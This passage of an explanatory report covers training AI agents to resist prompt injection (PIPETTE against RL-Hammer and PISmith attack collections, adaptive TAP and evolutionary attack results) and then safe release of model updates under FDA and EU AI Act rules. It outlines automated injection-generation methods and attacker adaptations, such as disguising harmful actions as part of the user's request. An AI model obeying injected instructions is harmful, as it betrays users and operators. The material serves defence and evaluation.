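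5. Every 25 training steps, the system adds new techniques to the list and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't go on collecting a bonus for the same discovery.

To check the explanation, the researchers used the same grades to measure how well each collection's techniques accounted for a family of attacks that none of the tools had seen. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving after the first 50 steps, and PIPETTE's eventually reached about 0.60. These results fit the explanation, but nobody has compared the grades with human judgements.

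PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections, so size itself was not the problem. PIPETTE also trained on 12 tasks per step, while the other tools trained on four. Over 250 steps, it made 3,000 visits to the 560 tasks, compared with 1,000 for the others, so some of its advantage may come from training on more tasks.

### Retraining without making the agent timid

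Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole attempt. An agent that ignores an injected instruction but abandons the user's task therefore scores zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE's training stage adds more detailed feedback and teaches the agent to check, before acting, whether what it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

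It also scores each token, a word or part of a word, in the agent's response. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is, so the system can compare how likely the agent would be to write a token if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it:

token score = ln(probability when told to ignore it / probability when told to obey it)

If the probabilities are 60% and 20%, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1, and training makes that token more likely. If they are reversed, the score is about −1.1.

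Retraining Qwen3-4B on PIPETTE's collection with ordinary reinforcement learning cut the success rate of one of the fixed attacks from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the extra feedback lowered it only a little further, to 1.4%, but raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 58%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the varied collection, and the feedback mainly helps the agent complete user tasks during an attack.

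Across five fixed attacks on AgentDojo, the full method reduced the average success rate from 33.3% to 0.5% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 0.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model got worse at harmless tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 63 of 97, up from 60, a difference small enough to be chance.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more often. The table shows how many of the same 40 tasks each of two automated searches attacked successfully, with about 250 attempts per task. One search, TAP, explores a tree of rewritten injections, and the other is an evolutionary search from Nasr and colleagues. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier training methods.

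| Model | Defence | TAP | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 3 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 | 28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Its built-in training | 20 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE added | 2 | 4 |

### How much 40 tasks can settle

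If the two collections were equally good, a gap at least as wide as the one between 19 and 11 hijacked tasks would still arise about one time in ten. In the other three comparisons of PISmith with RL-Hammer, the difference was only one or two tasks, and in one of them PISmith's collection did better. The study shows that more successful attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but it can't establish that PISmith's data is generally worse.

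PIPETTE's results are stronger because every comparison shows a difference in the same direction, and some of the differences are large. A fall from 37 hijacked tasks to four is far too large to be luck. But the exact rates remain uncertain. With four successful attacks in 40 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 24%, and even zero successes are compatible with a rate of 7%.

The 40 tasks also overlap, because they contain only 17 different attacker goals. All ten tasks in AgentDojo's Slack group pair a different user request with the same goal, so a model that learned to resist that goal could improve its score on all ten at once.

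He and colleagues chose these tasks because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) therefore advises treating the success rates as a stress test of known weak spots. They don't estimate how often attacks would work on ordinary tasks.

The attackers in the adaptive test were also fairly weak. A model with only four billion parameters wrote the injections, and its instructions didn't explain how PIPETTE works. An attacker who knew that the agent checks every action against the user's request could try to make a harmful action look like part of that request. Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked, so PIPETTE needs the same test before anyone relies on its low figures.

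### Do systems grow stronger from attacks?

Jin and Lee argue that AI systems should be antifragile, a word coined by the writer Nassim Taleb. A robust system withstands a shock, and a resilient one recovers from it. An antifragile system becomes better at handling later shocks, including kinds it has not encountered before. Jin and Lee want developers to keep exposing systems to rare and difficult events after release, in simulations or small trials where failures do little harm. They see this as an addition to ordinary safeguards.

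One objection is that regular updates already do the job. Jin and Lee reply that new weaknesses can appear faster than developers can patch them, and that patching assumes the threat will stay the same after each update. They also offer a mathematical argument about rare disasters. It compares the policy that looks best to the developer with the one that would really be best. The loss from choosing wrongly is at least

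c − (d + e)

Here c is how much the developer overrates the chosen policy, d is how much better that policy looks than the truly best one, and e is how much the developer misjudges the best one. Suppose a company values an agent that pays invoices automatically at 100 and one that asks for confirmation at 95. Their real values are 40 and 93 because the company has underestimated a rare but costly injection. It chooses automatic payment and loses 60 − (5 + 2) = 53 compared with asking for confirmation.

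Jin and Lee conclude that such disasters are inevitable in complex systems. But the theorem they rely on shows only that one can construct mistaken beliefs that lead to a disaster in any environment with at least three states and two steps, not that every developer holds such beliefs. The practical advice still holds, since testing with rare attacks is a good way to discover that a policy is worth 40 instead of 100.

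Evidence from retraining supports part of their position. Models trained on PIPETTE's attacks became much harder to hijack with methods they had not seen, and Anthropic's discovery of two weaknesses led it to build a cheaper system that probably resists more attacks. But training on attacks can make a system worse. Llama-3.1-8B lost more than half of its ability to do harmless tasks after fine-tuning on injections, and adversarial training cut the detection rate of one malware detector tested by Li and colleagues by more than half.

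Antifragility also requires improvement over many rounds, which these studies don't measure. PIPETTE attacked the original model and retrained it once. He and colleagues point out that one round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model. A second round may also be difficult, because an attacking model learns from its successful attacks and would have few against the hardened model. OpenAI and Google do repeat the cycle, but their accounts of Atlas and Workspace don't compare successive versions to show whether resistance to new techniques is growing.

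A developer could measure whether retraining helps against unfamiliar attacks by keeping several attack techniques out of all training and using them against every release, with the same attacker and the same number of attempts. If those attacks succeed less often each time, without a loss on harmless tasks, the system is learning defences that carry over to unfamiliar attacks. The developer would also have to test each release against the strongest attacker then available. If the original attacker does worse with every release but the strongest current attacker always does equally well, the defence is only keeping pace with attackers.

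## Approving, releasing and reversing an update

A retrained model can be better on average than the version in service and still be the wrong one to release. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 4%, or from 500 errors to 400 in a test of 10,000 cases. The new version may have fixed 100 errors and made no new ones, or it may have fixed 300 and made 200 new ones, in which case one in every 50 test cases was right before and is now wrong.

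### Counting the new errors

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term negative flip for a case that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is

NFR = negative flips / all test cases

In the example, it is 200 / 10,000 = 2%. The team can't calculate this figure from the two error rates alone, so it has to run both versions on the same cases and compare the answers one by one.

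*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes two measures. One is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, here 9,300 of 9,500, or 97.9%. The other is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, here 200 of 400. Users who had learned where the old model fails would be unprepared for half of the new one's errors. The paper also cites a finding that there can be many negative flips between two models that differ only in their random starting weights.

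A small gain in accuracy can hide many negative flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong. In one multiple-choice test in *MUSCLE* (2024), replacing the language model Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers were negative flips. On another test, replacing Phi 1.5 with Phi 2 raised accuracy from 69.8% to 78.0%, with only 3.1% negative flips.

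For a malware detector, the two kinds of negative flip need separate counts. One is a benign file that the new version wrongly flags, which takes an analyst some time to review. The other is malware that the old version caught and the new one misses. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls this a security regression, and it is more dangerous because attackers can reuse old files. An update can also make a model easier to attack without changing its answers on unaltered inputs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes samples that both versions classify correctly but that an attacker can alter so that only the new version gets them wrong.

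### Limiting them

One way to reduce negative flips is to count the cases that the old model got right more heavily in training. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) instead mix the weights of the old and new models. In the earlier example of forgetting, fine-tuning cut the weight of packing from 20 to 8. A packed file with two calls then scores 25 instead of 37 and falls below the alarm threshold of 30. With a weight of 14, halfway between the two, the file scores 31 and the detector still catches it. Schumann and colleagues found that mixing reduced negative flips without losing the new model's gain in accuracy.

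These methods don't always work. The one in *MUSCLE* trains a small add-on to keep the new model's answers compatible with the old one's. It cut the flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1% in the Llama example, but the rate rose from 3.1% to 3.3% in the Phi example. When a model learns additional classes, protecting the old ones can leave it undertrained on the new ones, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). Similarly, a new version that stays too close to the old one may keep the security weakness that the update was meant to fix.

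A team needs enough test files to tell whether an update meets a limit on flips. If it finds no flips among n files, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the new version loses less than 0.5% of known malware takes about 600 malicious files with no flips. With four flips among 1,000 files, the true rate could be as high as 0.9%. The team should also list the files that matter most, such as ransomware that has already hit the company, and block the release if the new version misses any of them.

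### Three test sets

The company needs three sets of files, and it should run both versions on each.

| Test set | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The original files of the trusted reference set, which no version has trained on | New kinds of malware |
| Recent | Files that arrived after the new version's training data ended | Errors in labels that have not yet settled |
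| Attack | Attacks that worked before, plus a new adaptive attack on each version | Attackers with more skill or a bigger budget than the testers |

Saved attacks unfairly favor the new version because they were built to beat the old one. A fair comparison uses a new attack on each version, with the same budget for both. The fixed set also loses value if developers keep adjusting candidates until one passes, so they should tune on other files and run the fixed set only on the version they intend to release. They should also run the explanation checks described earlier at this stage.

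### Running the new version silently

Next, the new version can run beside the old one on live files. The system records the new version's verdicts but acts only on the old version's. Anthropic tested its final classifier system this way on real traffic.

Silent running makes good use of scarce labels because analysts need to label only the files on which the versions disagree. A detector has only two possible answers, so exactly one version is right about each of those files. When the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the file can't affect the comparison.

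Suppose the company's two versions disagree on 150 of the month's 10,000 files. The analysts can label all 150, since they can label up to 300 files of their choice. The new version is right on 90 of the 150 and the old one on 60.

| | Old version | Fixed by the new version | New errors | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware missed | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Benign files flagged | 90 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
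| All errors | 190 | 90 | 60 | 160 |

The labels alone show that the new version makes 30 fewer errors. The totals of 190 and 160 also depend on the random sample, because labelling the files on which the versions disagree doesn't count the malware that both miss. The 20 newly missed malicious files are worth checking individually. If 14 of them belong to one family, the team can retrain with more examples of that family or add a temporary rule.

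A silent test can't show how people will react to the new alerts, or what attackers will do once they can probe the new version. It also works less well for an AI agent, because the system can record the first action the new version would have taken but not what would have happened next.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. The size of the first stage should depend on how rare a fault the team wants to find. The new version has to handle about 3,000 files for the team to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that affects one file in 1,000. A supplier that scans a million files a day reaches that number in about seven hours with 1% of its traffic. The company would need 30 months at 1%, so it should start with about 30% of its files and wait a month.

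If two versions are in service and the system picks one at random for each file, an attacker can resubmit a rejected file until the weaker version handles it. Assigning each office or customer to a single version prevents this, though the groups should be similar enough to compare.

### A tested way back

To reverse an update, the team needs the old model file along with its thresholds, the code that computes its features and the reference averages for its explanations. Before the release, the team should switch one office back to the old version and check that a stored set of files gets exactly the same scores as before. It should also decide in advance what will trigger a reversal, such as a missed file from the priority list or twice the usual number of alerts in a day, and who can order one at night.

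Going back to the old version doesn't undo the decisions the new version has already made. If the new version was in service for three days, it handled about 1,000 files, and the old version should rescan the ones the new version let through. The old version also still has the weaknesses that led to the update, and attackers may know them well. After reversing a security update, the team therefore has to keep any temporary rules against known attacks in place.

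### When attackers move faster than approval

All this can take weeks, while an attacker may adapt within hours. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search typically first succeeded against each defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro in fewer than 50 queries. Suppose a new trick gets five extra malicious files a day past the company's detector. During a three-week review of the next version, 105 would get through. If a block-list rule that catches four in five of them goes live within an hour, only about 21 would.

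Skipping the review would be risky. Li and colleagues' detector fell from 70% to 31% detection after adversarial training. If an update had a similar effect, the company would miss about 13 more files a day, far more than it would miss because of the attack itself. Running the new version on the recent test set would reveal the problem the same day, so automating the tests shortens the review while keeping its main protection.

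A company can also approve some kinds of change in advance, on fixed conditions:

| Change | Condition for release without a new review |
|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | It stays within a range already tested on recent files, for example with at most 135 false alarms a month |
| Block-list entry | It matches none of a large set of legitimate files, and it expires after 30 days unless someone renews it |
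| Retraining with the same design and data sources | The new version passes every release test, including the limit on negative flips |
| Switching off one of an agent's tools | The agent can still do its essential work |

A full review is necessary for new input features, a new source of data or labels, a different base model, a new purpose or group of users, any new tool or permission for an agent, and the permanent removal of a protection.

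Changing a threshold can change who is affected, even if the model stays the same. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a personnel department that adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in software that ranks job applicants. This may change the risks even though the code and training data are the same. Advance approval should therefore cover only a tested range of thresholds.

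Attackers can also abuse the emergency route. They can disrupt the company without breaking into anything by getting a legitimate program onto the block list, and by creating an emergency they may get poisoned files into a hurried retraining. The emergency route should therefore allow only changes that the team can reverse in minutes, followed by a review within a few days.

### Change control plans for medical AI

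American medical regulation has a formal version of advance approval. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. With a predetermined change control plan, it describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in final form in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

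1. A description of the planned modifications. A maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it twice a year on images from new scanner models.
2. A protocol for developing, validating and releasing each modification, with acceptance criteria set beforehand. The stroke software might have to find at least 92% of strokes in scans from hospitals that supplied no training data.
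3. An assessment of the modifications' benefits and risks, such as a drop in performance on older scanners.

The manufacturer can then release an update covered by the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The guidance applies to all three main routes to market, from devices similar to existing ones to those with the highest risk. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling, quality-system duties and the modifications that still require a new submission. A plan does not permit unrestricted model replacement, new intended uses or learning without supervision, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

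Most manufacturers have not used this option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. An undated item in Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance* puts the total number of devices with plans at around 107, but does not include the number that use AI. These figures do not cover the updates manufacturers made under their plans or how patients fared afterwards.

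*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one such update, to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the system correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The manufacturer also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in any of the patient subgroups it checked.

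These conditions are sound, but they compare averages. If the new version detects the disease in five patients of a subgroup whom the old version missed, and misses it in five others whom the old version detected, the subgroup's sensitivity stays the same. Checking the update against a limit on negative flips would reveal the five new misses.

Other countries may adopt similar plans. In August, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, finalised *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the document lists principles for regulators and the main elements of a manufacturer's plan. The rules for medical devices built on generative AI are less settled. The FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper that month how it should assess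 these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest product rules for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants and many AI medical devices. The company's malware detector would probably not count as high-risk.

*Article 15*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, security measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to fool the model.

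The article also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. For example, a hiring tool that learns from the careers of the people it recommended gets no data on how rejected applicants would have done, so an early bias can reinforce itself. The provider has to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loop that remains.

Article 15 gives no numbers for an "appropriate" level and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmark development, so a provider has to choose its own limits and be able to defend them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15.

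*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Throughout a system's lifetime, they must actively collect and analyse data on its performance and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. They must include their monitoring plan in the technical documentation.

In a hospital example from CERRE, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. An update covered by the first system's change plan makes that system more accurate for elderly patients. But the update also changes what the risk scores mean, so the second system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. A release test for the first system therefore has to include the systems that use its output.

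A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale, and some updates require a new one. The Commission's *Recital 128* says a new assessment is needed when a change may affect compliance or when the system's purpose changes. Changes to systems that keep learning are exempt if the provider planned them and had them assessed at the outset. CERRE notes that providers can therefore choose how broadly to define the first assessment. It considers several common cases unclear, including routine retraining that shifts performance between demographic groups. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

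The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the text of Article 15.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 15, begin for listed uses such as hiring |
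| 2 August 2028 | The same rules begin for AI covered by EU product laws, such as those on medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply, including older ones |

The postponement doesn't mention Article 72, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it does postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that providers must monitor those systems against. The monitoring duty therefore appears to have little practical effect until those rules and requirements begin to apply.

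A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. For example, a hiring tool first sold in 2026 could become subject to the full rules in 2028 if its supplier redesigns it around a new base model. The amendment also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the conditions in a separate EU law on the security of digital products.

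### The record of an update

An outside reviewer should be able to work out from one document what changed, why, and on what evidence the company approved it. The record for the company's update might read as follows:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | Version 15 replaces version 14. Retrained from scratch with 1,800 newly labelled files. Same features, same threshold of 30. |
| Why | Missed malware exceeded the tolerance for three months. Analysts traced most of it to one family whose authors had stopped packing their files. |
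| Training data | Sources, dates and labellers of all new files. 35 files left out because their source was unknown. |
| Test results | Both versions' results on the fixed, recent and attack sets, with the attackers' budget and knowledge. |
| New errors | 60 in a month of silent running: 20 missed malicious files and 40 false alarms. A temporary rule covers 14 of the 20. |
| Explanations | On the same files, with the same reference averages, packing moves a score by 4.5 points on average, down from 7.5. A missing signature moves it by 4, up from 1. |
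| Decision | Who approved the release, who objected and why, the stages, and the conditions for going back. |
| Not tested | Attackers who have a copy of the model. |

The entry on explanations should also give the reason for each large difference. Less weight on packing makes sense if malware authors have stopped using it. But if a missing signature gained weight only because one supplier's malicious files were all unsigned, the new version has learned to recognise the supplier, and the company should not release it.

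A full list of known errors would help attackers, so the public record can be shorter than the reviewer's. The reviewer can check the record by choosing ten of the 60 new errors and running the old and new systems on the files involved. This requires the company to have kept those files and both systems in working order.
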